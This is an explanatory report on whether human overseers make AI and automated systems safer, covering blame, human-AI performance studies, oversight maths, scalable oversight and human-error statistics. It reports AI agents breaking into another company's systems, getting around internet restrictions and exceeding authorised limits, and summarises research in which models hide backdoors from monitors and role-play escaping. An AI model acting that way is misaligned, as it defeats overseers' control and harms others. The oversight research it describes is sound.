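Even if a human overseer can't prevent an accident, a company may find her useful because she can take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include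 Air France 447, where public attention focused on the pilots although the automation had left them in a confusing situation.

In 2019, prosecutors decided they had no basis for criminally charging Uber over the Tempe crash. They later charged the employee behind the wheel, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. This fits Elish's argument only in part. The employee could have braked if she had been watching the road, so she was not blameless. But Uber had chosen to leave her alone with a monotonous task.

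Misplaced blame also weakens the financial case for good oversight. Under the liability formula, a company that can shift responsibility to an operator pays for a smaller share of the harm, so it has less reason to give operators the time, training and controls they need. A law that requires a human overseer could make this worse if courts treated the overseer's presence as proof that the company had been careful. To avoid this, courts would have to ask whether the overseer had a realistic chance to prevent the accident.

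### What the AI developers did in 2026

AI companies face the pressure that Critch describes, and their conduct in 2026 gives some support to both sides. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is very close to the reasoning of Critch's boards, which might accept a delay if their rivals did the same but would not accept one alone.

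OpenAI, by contrast, slowed its development later in the year. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after another agent got around its internet restrictions, the company announced a broader pause. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

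These decisions are evidence against the simplest version of the competition argument, that no company can stop while its rivals continue. OpenAI gave up time and probably revenue while its rivals were free to go on. But most of the pauses followed incidents that were hard to ignore, and an embarrassed company has reasons to stop that have little to do with long-term control. The shelved release is somewhat better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public had the model.

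The pauses are weaker evidence about a slow loss of oversight, which may never cause an incident dramatic enough to make anyone pause. They were also voluntary. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. It didn't have to convince a regulator first, as an aircraft manufacturer must before removing a pilot from the cockpit.

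## Does a person in the loop make an AI system safer, and under what conditions?

A person in the loop makes an AI system safer if she prevents more harm than she causes, which gets harder as the system improves. In experiments, people working with AI usually do better than people alone, but on average they do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. People seem to help most when they know something relevant that the AI doesn't, and when an unnecessary intervention does little damage.

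### Person, machine or both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, combinations scored about 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone (Hedges' g). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination did better than about 74% of people working alone. But combinations scored about 0.23 standard deviations lower than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

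That average combines cases with opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For instance, one research team used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. People working with the AI did better than either alone at recognising birds, but not at spotting fake hotel reviews.

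A randomised trial with 70 doctors fits the same pattern. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had the doctors diagnose written cases with help from a customised version of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the AI's answer first, and others had to give their own first.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
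| Diagnosis, AI's answer first | 75% | 87% | 85% |
| Diagnosis, doctor's answer first | 75% | 87% | 82% |

The paper's abstract gives the AI's score as 90% instead of 87%. With either figure, the difference in score between the doctors using AI and the AI alone was not significant.

The overall pattern is the same with newer models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents also did nearly all of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are provisional.

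Operators who make a chemical plant's average results slightly worse could still be worth keeping if they prevent one explosion. These experiments mostly measured average performance, whereas a plant keeps operators largely for the rare failure that could destroy it. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person also made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, which is a different job from watching a controller.

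People and AI may do better when they split a task than when both do all of it. In 2024, only three experiments had assigned them separate parts in advance, and the average gain in those experiments could easily have been due to chance. The 2026 update found better results where people and AI divided the work, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

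In some US courts, an algorithm predicts whether a defendant released before trial will miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. The judge can overrule it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined how well judges in a large mid-Atlantic city used this power.

Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from what happened when more lenient judges released similar defendants. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge didn't look worse just for being lenient.

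When the judges overruled the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The good judges had about as much experience as the others, and they overruled the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. The difference seemed to be in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, and they were much more likely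 to have worked in law enforcement.

An operator can help or do harm by overruling a controller. If she knows a contractor is working on a pump, she has good reason to overrule a controller that lacks that information. If she overrules it because another plant exploded last week, she probably makes things worse. Unlike a judge, she often sees the result soon enough to learn from it. The study also had to estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, because judges always made the final decision.

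Public pressure doesn't seem to improve these decisions. A later paper by the same researchers, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, but defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

Advice can also affect a decision by making one option less risky for the person who decides. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which fits the idea that judges feel safer when they have advice to point to. An operator who overrules a controller has no advice to point to if she turns out to be wrong. If her company punishes every unnecessary shutdown, she will learn not to overrule the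 controller.

### Why a checker needs her own evidence

Suppose a machine takes 10,000 actions and gets 100 of them wrong, an error rate of 1%. If a person checks every action against her own gauges and misses 10% of the errors, 10 get through, and the error rate falls to 0.1%. If she relies on the machine's own account of its work, she may miss 80% of the errors, so 80 get through and the rate falls only to 0.8%.

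The general rule is

P(error gets through) = P(machine errs) × P(person misses it, given that the machine erred)

People often use the person's ordinary miss rate for the second term. That is correct only if whatever misled the machine doesn't also mislead the person. The assumption fails if both rely on the same faulty sensor, or if an AI agent gives the person a misleading report.

Adding reviewers doesn't help catch errors that are missing from the evidence they all look at. Suppose that 70 of the 100 errors leave no trace in the machine's report, and that each reviewer misses a third of the other 30. One reviewer lets 80 through, two let about 73 through, and no number of reviewers can get it below 70. An independent gauge could help more than extra reviewers because it could reveal some of the errors that the report doesn't show.

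*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), sensibly concludes that if people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation using the system should treat it as if it were already running on its own.

A checker can also turn correct actions into wrong ones. Gaube and colleagues therefore think the best oversight would reduce the risks from human intervention as well as those from the AI. The last row of this table shows why.

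| Per 10,000 actions | Machine errors that get through | Correct actions she spoils | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Person with her own gauges | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Person relying on the machine's account | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Person with her own gauges who spoils 1% of correct actions | 10 | 99 | 109 |

In the last row she catches 90% of the machine's errors and still makes the system slightly worse, because the machine is right 99 times as often as it is wrong. She reduces harm only if

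e × (1 − m) > (1 − e) × w × k

where e is the machine's error rate, m is the share of its errors that she misses, w is the share of correct actions that she spoils, and k is the harm from a spoiled action relative to a missed error. With e at 1%, m at 10% and equal harm (k = 1), she has to spoil fewer than about 0.9% of correct actions. If engineers make the machine ten times more reliable, she can spoil only about one in 1,100.

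This could explain why people lowered performance when the AI was better than they were. A mediocre checker can still be worth having if unnecessary interventions do little harm. If each does only a tenth as much harm as a missed error, the checker can intervene wrongly in about 9% of correct actions before doing more harm than good. An overcautious operator can therefore still be useful at a plant that can pause with little harm, but not for a driverless car at an intersection, where stopping unnecessarily can be dangerous.

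### Planted faults

Airports test their baggage screeners by occasionally adding a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener misses it, she gets a message saying so (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). Weapons therefore appear on her screen more often, she gets feedback that she would otherwise almost never get, and the airport can measure her performance. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* treats better detection as a likely benefit, but infers it partly from research on feedback and motivation.

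Laboratory experiments give more direct support. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 32 students looked for two rare letters among similar shapes. Adding searches with a planted letter raised their detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%, without significantly increasing false alarms. But in another experiment, when the researchers planted only one of the two letters, students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that planting a letter draws people's attention to similar shapes rather than making them search more thoroughly.

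Planted faults may therefore do little to help people notice a fault that nobody has thought of. Each real letter also appeared in 10% of the ordinary searches, far more often than a serious fault occurs in a well-run plant.

They are more clearly useful for measurement, because a company can use them to measure m in the formula above instead of guessing it. The company should include some faults of a kind its reviewers have never seen, so that the result doesn't overstate how well they perform. It should also plant the faults in a simulator or in proposed code, because an operator who reacts to a fake reading in a live plant could cause a real accident.

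### Judging before seeing the answer

Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. Asking them to answer first should therefore make their judgement more independent.

The trial with doctors gives this remedy little support. Those who answered first scored three percentage points lower than those who saw the AI's answer first, a difference that could be due to chance. They did significantly worse on the most practical part of the task, choosing a final diagnosis and the next steps.

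That isn't surprising when the AI is better than the doctor, because a doctor who judges independently then gives up some accuracy. Independence should help when the AI is wrong, but the AI in this trial was mostly right. The EDPS describes a mammogram study in which 27 radiologists, whatever their experience, were significantly less accurate when the AI gave wrong suggestions. A better test would combine the two designs, showing doctors deliberately wrong AI answers before their judgement in some cases and after it in others.

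The AI wasn't fully independent either. The researchers told it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but they saw signs in the transcripts that the answer influenced it anyway. A developer who wants an independent second opinion should keep the doctor's answer out of the AI's input.

Answering first also takes time that reviewers may not have. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check them all, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. These small design workshops didn't establish which approach catches the most errors, but they suggest that a company should save independent judgement for a few important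 decisions.

### Practice without the AI

Regular manual operation and drills without AI are meant to prevent skill loss, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect. Pilots' reasoning seems to fade faster than their handling skills, so a drill in which operators only move valves may train the wrong skill. Parasuraman's experiments with automation of changing reliability suggest that some variety helps people stay alert, but they don't show that a monthly drill does.

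Manual operation also has drawbacks. At Yokkaichi, it would mean giving up some of the steam savings and accepting ordinary human mistakes on a live column, both of which a simulator avoids.

Drills are worth running even if they don't improve anyone's skill, because they show whether crews can control the process without the AI. A plant could switch off the AI in its simulator without warning, measure how long each crew takes to stabilise the process, and compare the results from year to year. If the crews can't stabilise it, the company should stop counting manual control as a safeguard until they can.

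Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating supervisors and building pauses into an agent's work. These are reasonable proposals, but a pause helps only if the supervisor uses it to look at evidence instead of just clicking through.

### Limits on what the system may do

A limit on what the system can do doesn't depend on anyone's attention. In the risk formula from the beginning, it reduces the number of dangerous faults or the harm from each one, even if people catch the same share of faults as before.

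The EDPS warns that automated systems often can't recognise when they are outside the conditions they were designed for, so people shouldn't rely on them to hand over control in time. It recommends guardrails that halt or change the system's actions when this happens. The most dependable guardrails are based on something engineers can measure separately from the AI, such as pressure or the total value of outstanding orders. A rule that the AI must stop when it is uncertain is much weaker, because it won't apply when the AI is confident but wrong.

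The evidence for limits comes mainly from engineering practice and from cases such as Knight Capital, where a working limit could have stopped the losses early. But limits are unusually easy to test. Engineers can send a forbidden command in a simulator and see whether the limit blocks it, while they have no similar test for how attentive an operator will be in five years.

Limits fail when engineers don't know in advance which actions are dangerous, or when individually harmless actions add up to harm. For example, an agent that may spend up to $1,000 per purchase without approval could make 500 purchases in an afternoon, so the company also needs a limit on total spending. It can then reserve human approval for the few actions that are large or irreversible.

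### AI that checks AI

If people can't check everything, AI systems could do some of the checking for them. Researchers call this scalable oversight, meaning methods that let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a stronger system. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several proposals, including debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides, and self-critique, in which a model looks for faults in its own answer.

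In an encouraging early experiment, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people could chat with an unreliable language model while they worked on difficult tasks. The participants did substantially better than the model alone and than they had done unaided. Such a gain is possible but can't be taken for granted, since the meta-analyses didn't find one on average.

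Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the overseer falls further behind. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tried to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. In one game, Houdini hid a malicious function in a working program and Guard had to find it. The researchers rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess, in which Guard's chance of winning is

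p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_H and E_G are Houdini's and Guard's scores in that game. A Guard 400 points behind would win about 9% of the time. But a model's score in a game also depends on the game itself, so a generally weaker model can still have the advantage if the game favours Guards.

From the results, they calculated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system were 400 points stronger in general ability:

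| Game | What the Guard must do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping, in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Even the debate result is weak, because a judge guessing between two sides would be right about half the time. The rates fall further for stronger systems.

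These figures already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step must succeed, which limits how much a chain helps. Suppose a game favours Guards enough that a Guard has an even chance against a Houdini 400 points stronger. Under the formula, putting one model halfway between them gives a 76% chance at each of two steps, or 58% overall. With three evenly spaced models between them, the overall chance is 52%.

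There are reasons not to take the percentages literally. They come from trends fitted to games between models, with no human overseer. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis didn't win much more than half of their games against the weakest Guards, so the 10% figure probably depends on extending the trend to stronger systems. Smarter models were more likely to produce a working backdoor, but they were no better at hiding one. Engels and colleagues add that the backdoors were often obvious to people. But real attackers could make a backdoor harder to find by spreading it across several files.

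AI checkers can still be very useful when the checker isn't weaker than the AI it checks or the danger is familiar. The automatic check in Anthropic's coding agent, for example, reportedly caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But adding more checkers doesn't help if they all miss the same fault, and every model in the simulated timber kiln missed the same drifting humidity sensor. Using models from different companies may reduce the problem, but *AutoAnalysis*, which had a model from another family audit its AI agents, warns that such models may still make similar errors.

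### What people still have to verify

People can check the AI's work without repeating it, but they need some evidence that neither the AI nor its AI checker produced. In a chemical plant, that could be a laboratory analysis of the product or a reading from a separate gauge. In software, it could be a test written by someone who hasn't seen the code. People also have to confirm that the stop button works, and that the system's goals and limits are the ones the company wants. An AI checker can't confirm the last point, because it can only compare the system's behaviour with the instructions it has been given.

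The AI checker needs testing too, preferably with planted faults that its developer hasn't seen. A small test doesn't prove much. If people examine 30 of its decisions and find every one correct, its true error rate could still be almost 10%.

People need to review some of the cases where an AI and its checker agree, which are much more numerous than the cases where they disagree. Reviewing only the disagreements is an efficient way to find many errors, but it cannot find an error that both systems make.

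## How much harm do human error and biased judgement cause?

Human error and poor judgement do a great deal of harm, but nobody has a reliable figure for the total. Investigators can usually find a human mistake behind an accident, so the share they blame on people depends heavily on how far back they look. Biased decisions often cause no accident for investigators to examine. Most accidents that people prevent are also missing from the statistics.

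### What the 94% figure measures

For years, officials and driverless-car companies said that human error causes 94% of car crashes. The number comes from a survey by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. From 2005 to 2007, its researchers went to crash scenes while the police were still there, examined the vehicles and interviewed drivers and witnesses. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) reports that they assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in an estimated 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2%, and to the road or the weather in 2%.

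The critical reason is the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent. It is often the last failure in a chain of events, and researchers normally chose only one per crash. NHTSA warned readers not to interpret it as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

An example in NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) shows why. A woman in a pickup truck tried to pass a minivan in heavy rain, on a curving highway that narrowed from four lanes to three. She lost control and hit a concrete barrier. Her rear tyres were almost bald. The researchers noted the tyres and the wet road, but recorded the critical reason as driving too fast for the conditions, so the crash counts towards the 94%. In another crash, a driver went through a stop sign that overgrown leaves had completely hidden. The researchers assigned the critical reason for that crash to the road.

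Most crashes happen only when several things go wrong. Suppose that 94 of 100 crashes involve a driver's mistake, and 60 of those would not have happened on a better-designed road. Rebuilding the roads would prevent at least 60 crashes, even if researchers recorded only the last failure in each crash and so attributed just 2 to the road. The share that better drivers could prevent and the share that better roads could prevent can therefore add up to far more than 100%.

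The survey's 2% figure for vehicles is especially weak because the researchers mostly judged a vehicle's condition by looking at the outside. A member of the public nevertheless used the figure in written testimony to Maine's legislature to argue against vehicle safety inspections.

Older studies produced similar numbers. A 1979 US study found that driver error contributed to 92.6% of accidents, according to the website Visual Expert, and Stanford CIS (2013) lists figures of 95% from a 1980 British study and 99% from a 2001 American one. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a driver is nearly always doing something just before a crash, so researchers who look for a driver's contribution will usually find one.

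In Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022), Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, complained that repeating the 94 percent figure was "almost letting everybody else off the hook", including road designers and regulators. She also objected that driverless-car companies used it to suggest their cars would fix the problem. NHTSA removed the figure from its materials within days of her first public criticism.

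Driverless cars might not prevent most crashes, even if they eliminated distracted and drowsy driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, analysed more than 5,000 crashes from the same survey. According to IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), errors of perception alone accounted for 23% and incapacitated drivers for 10%. The rest included crashes in which drivers chose to speed or misjudged what someone else would do. Driverless cars would avoid those only if their designers put safety ahead of passengers' convenience. Claims Journal's *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study’s Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* (2020) reports an industry group's reply that companies were already designing their cars to put safety first and could prevent about 72% of crashes. Both estimates are predictions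 from records of past crashes, so the actual crash rates of driverless cars are better evidence.

The 94% figure is also a share of crashes, so it doesn't measure how often people make mistakes. In 2007, crashes killed 41,059 people in the United States. Americans drove about 3 trillion miles that year, or roughly 73 million miles for every death. This rate is a more useful baseline, although it averages over drunk and sober drivers, old and new cars, and every kind of road and weather.

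### Errors at the controls and earlier decisions

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason distinguished active errors, which have an almost immediate effect, from latent errors, which can lie dormant for years until something else triggers them. Pilots and control-room operators tend to make active errors, while designers, managers and maintenance planners tend to make latent ones. Reason argued that operators often inherit defects that others built into the system, and merely add the last condition needed for an accident.

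The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010 involved both human error and biased judgement. It killed 11 workers, and oil leaked from the well for 87 days. The US presidential commission that investigated the disaster described it in *Deep Water* (2011).

The rig's crew were closing up a well for BP and had to test whether the cement at the bottom was holding back the oil and gas. If the cement was holding, the pressure should have stayed at zero after the crew released it, but it rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch in the drill pipe. The crew accepted a mistaken explanation for this, repeated the test on a different pipe, saw no flow, and decided that the well was sealed. Later that evening, oil and gas were entering the well, and the crew missed the signs for more than half an hour.

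The crew's errors were serious, but other people had made them more likely and more dangerous. BP and Transocean, which owned the rig, had no standard procedure for interpreting the test and hadn't formally trained the crew to do so. Government rules didn't require the test. Halliburton, the cementing contractor, had laboratory results suggesting that the cement mix was unstable. BP had also planned to replace the heavy drilling fluid, which helped hold back the pressure, with lighter seawater before setting a second cement plug. The commission traced most of the mistakes to failures of management.

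The commission also criticised how the crew monitored the well. They sat in front of the displays for 12 hours at a time, and safety depended on the right person looking at the right data at the right moment. The commission saw no reason why the displays couldn't include automatic alarms. This criticism was reasonable, given what the vigilance experiments found about long watches.

Better automation might therefore have caught the rising pressure, but it would not have corrected the cement mix or the plan to remove the heavy fluid. Replacing an operator with an AI controller removes the operator's errors at the controls but not the earlier ones. It also adds decisions by the people who train, install and maintain the controller. Human mistakes allowed Knight Capital's software to place its disastrous orders. After two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system, the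 NTSB likewise pointed to gaps in federal oversight as well as overreliance on the automation.

Reason's distinction is better for finding what to fix than for measuring harm. Investigators who look back far enough can nearly always find a questionable decision by a manager, and many companies make similar decisions without an accident. Someone could blame management for nearly every accident by counting only latent errors, or blame the operator by counting only the last failure.

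### How likely is an operator to get a task wrong?

Serious nuclear accidents are too rare for analysts to work out error rates by counting them, so analysts estimate the probability that a person will fail at a particular task. SPAR-H, a method developed for the US nuclear regulator, starts with a probability of 0.01 for getting a diagnosis wrong and 0.001 for making an error in a simple action such as operating a switch. The analyst then multiplies these by factors for the person's working conditions.

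Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method’s Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, list the factors from the original version of 1995. High stress with adequate time multiplies the probability by 5, and little experience with poor training multiplies it by 10. An inexperienced, poorly trained operator who has to open a valve in an emergency therefore has an error probability of

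0.001 × 5 × 10 = 0.05

or one in 20. The same factors give very different results for other operators, and for tasks that require a diagnosis:

| Conditions, with adequate time | Combined factor | Wrong diagnosis | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stress, experienced, well trained | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| High stress, experienced, well trained | 2.5 | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Low stress, inexperienced, poorly trained | 10 | 10% | 1% |
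| High stress, inexperienced, poorly trained | 50 | 50% | 5% |

If the operator doesn't have enough time, the method assumes that she will fail. It makes no difference how good she is.

*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) points out that most real tasks require a diagnosis as well as an action. In the last row of the table, the operator would have only a 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5% chance of getting both right. It also warns analysts against counting the same difficulty twice. If a task takes a long time only because it is complicated, an analyst shouldn't penalise the operator for both complexity and lack of time.

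These estimates suggest that there is no single human error rate to compare with an AI system's, since the operator in the last row is 100 times as likely to make a mistake as the one in the first. The estimates also give a rough sense of how much deskilling could increase errors. The factor for experience and training is 20 times higher for someone inexperienced and poorly trained than for someone experienced and well trained, and an operator who had supervised a machine for ten years would probably fall somewhere in between.

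The numbers look more precise than they are. Many come from nuclear studies of the 1970s and 1980s, and the method's developers filled some of the gaps with expert judgement. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the conditions may not affect people independently and that their effects may not multiply. Later versions separated time, stress and complexity and revised several factors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has a newer method that separately considers whether people detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do, carry out the decision and coordinate with other teams. Its error probabilities draw on simulators, plant records and experiments, but still rely partly on expert judgement.

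### When a formula beats an expert

An operator who means to open one valve and opens another has made a slip. In a case of poor judgement, the person does what she intended but has weighed the evidence badly. Interlocks and clearer labels can prevent slips, but they do little to correct an engineer who wrongly believes that a corroded pipe will last another five years.

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared expert judgement with simple formulas. The studies covered predictions such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a student would succeed. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them.

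*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies comparing expert judgement with formulas and similar methods. The formulas and similar methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, while the experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. The experts' experience made little difference. The two were about equally accurate in many of the studies, so the results don't support the popular claim that experts are hopeless.

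Formulas outperform people partly because they treat the same facts the same way every time. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a simple formula to imitate each of 29 clinical psychologists who were diagnosing patients from test scores. Most of the formulas were slightly more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. The formulas used no information that the psychologists lacked, but their results did not vary with mood or fatigue.

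Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The few judges who beat the algorithm in the study by Angelova and colleagues may have been good at spotting such exceptions, while the rest may have seen exceptions too often.

Bail decisions show how much harm poor judgement can cause. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) describes an algorithm trained on several years of New York City cases to predict which defendants would miss a court date if released. In a simulation, following the algorithm's advice reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants released, or reduced the number of people detained by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed dates. The judges had released almost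 half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%.

This was a simulation, and the researchers had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Judges may also have goals that the algorithm ignored, such as keeping a parent with her children. The algorithm still outperformed the judges on several other measures the researchers tried, including violent crime and racial disparities in detention.

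None of the harm from these decisions would appear in a count of accidents. When a judge needlessly detains someone who would have come back to court, nobody finds out, because the defendant never gets the chance to come back. A plant manager who shuts down a safe process may likewise never learn that it was safe.

### The same case, a different answer

People judging the same case can also disagree widely. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a study in which 208 US federal judges set sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. The average prison term was 7 years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.8 years on average. At an insurance company, executives expected two employees who priced the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

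Kahneman and his co-authors call this unwanted variation noise. They reserve "bias" for an error that tends in one direction, whether or not it involves prejudice. For numerical judgements, they use a standard formula for the average squared error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a company's engineers overestimate the remaining life of its pipes by one year on average, and their estimates for identical pipes have a standard deviation of two years. The mean squared error is 1² + 2² = 5. Removing the bias would reduce it to 4, while removing the noise would reduce it to 1. In this example, the company would reduce error much more by making its engineers' estimates consistent than by correcting their optimism.

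A conventional program gives the same answer whenever it gets the same data, so it has no noise of this kind, though AI agents can have some because their output may vary from run to run. But noise is less likely than a shared bias to cause many failures at once. Fifty engineers who misjudge fifty pipes in different ways are unlikely to cause fifty leaks in the same month, whereas a program that overestimates the life of every pipe could. An AI system can therefore make better decisions than people on average and still be more likely to cause a very large accident.

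### Programs that copy human bias

Replacing people with a program doesn't remove their prejudices if the program learns from their decisions. Around 1980, a doctor at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to imitate the staff who screened applicants, and adjusted it until it agreed with them at least 90% of the time. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) reports that Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of discrimination. The program had reproduced the staff's existing bias by giving worse scores to women and to people with non-European names, and may have kept as many as 60 applicants a year from getting an interview.

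The program made the bias easier to prove, because investigators could examine how it weighted each fact, which they could not have done with a human selector. Modern AI systems are harder to inspect than a short list of weights, but a company can still test a system by giving it thousands of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the results.

Kleinberg's algorithm avoided copying the judges because it learned from whether defendants returned to court. Learning from outcomes helps only if they are recorded fairly. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, an algorithm that learns to predict arrests will overestimate that group's risk of offending. A maintenance system could make a similar mistake if it learned from reported faults at plants where some crews report far more than others.

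### Accidents that people prevented

On 11 March 2011, a huge earthquake struck off the coast of Japan, and all four reactors at the Fukushima Daini nuclear plant shut down automatically. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. A tsunami then flooded pumps, motors and electrical equipment, and three of the reactors lost all their normal ways of removing that heat. At Fukushima Daiichi, about 12 km away, the fuel melted in three reactors.

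*Improved Nuclear Emergency Management System Reflecting Lessons Learned from the Emergency Response* (Kawamura and Narabayashi, 2021) describes how the staff at Daini prevented this. They first kept the fuel under water with a steam-driven pump that still worked. Then they lowered the pressure in the reactors and switched to a system not originally designed to inject water into them. By the next morning, the pool meant to limit pressure in Unit 1's containment had reached 100°C and could no longer do so. The operators used the same improvised water supply to spray the containment and slow the rise in pressure.

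Other staff had meanwhile inspected the damage and ordered replacement motors and cable. To restore the cooling, they needed electricity from a building about 800 metres away. According to *The Heroic Mission to Save Fukushima Daini*, an article on Nippon.com, 200 people laid 9 km of cable in about 30 hours, a job that would normally take a month for 20 people with construction machinery. The cable weighed 45 tonnes. All the reactors were in a cold, stable state within four days, and water samples from Unit 1 showed no sign of fuel damage.

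Kawamura worked for TEPCO, the company that ran both plants, and so had an interest in a favourable account. Daini was also luckier than Daiichi, because one of its outside power lines survived the earthquake and one reactor kept a working cooling system. The comparison doesn't prove that Daini had the better staff, but it is hard to see how its reactors would have survived with nobody there.

A count of reactor meltdowns includes three at Daiichi and none at Daini, so it leaves out the rescue at Daini. This omission can badly distort a comparison between people and machines. Suppose the equipment at a chemical company produces 1,000 dangerous faults a year. Operators correct 990 of them, and the other 10 lead to accidents. The operators' own mistakes cause another 40 accidents. Investigators would then attribute 40 of the 50 accidents, or 80%, to human error.

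That figure alone could mislead a manager into expecting an automatic controller to prevent most of the accidents, because it leaves out the 1,000 equipment faults the controller would also have to deal with. Even if the controller made no mistakes of its own, it would have to correct more than 95% of those faults to do better than the operators. If it corrected 90%, there would be 100 accidents a year, twice as many as before, and none would count as operator error.

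Machines also prevent accidents that never enter the statistics, as the automatic shutdown at Daini did. But the accidents people prevent are probably harder to count, because a control system usually records each shutdown, while an operator who hears an odd noise and closes a valve may not write it down.

Some rescues also correct other people's mistakes. A fair account of Daini would credit the staff who kept the reactors cool, but it would also include the earlier decisions that left vital pumps and electrical panels where a tsunami could flood them.

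## What does the safety record of automated and AI-run systems show?

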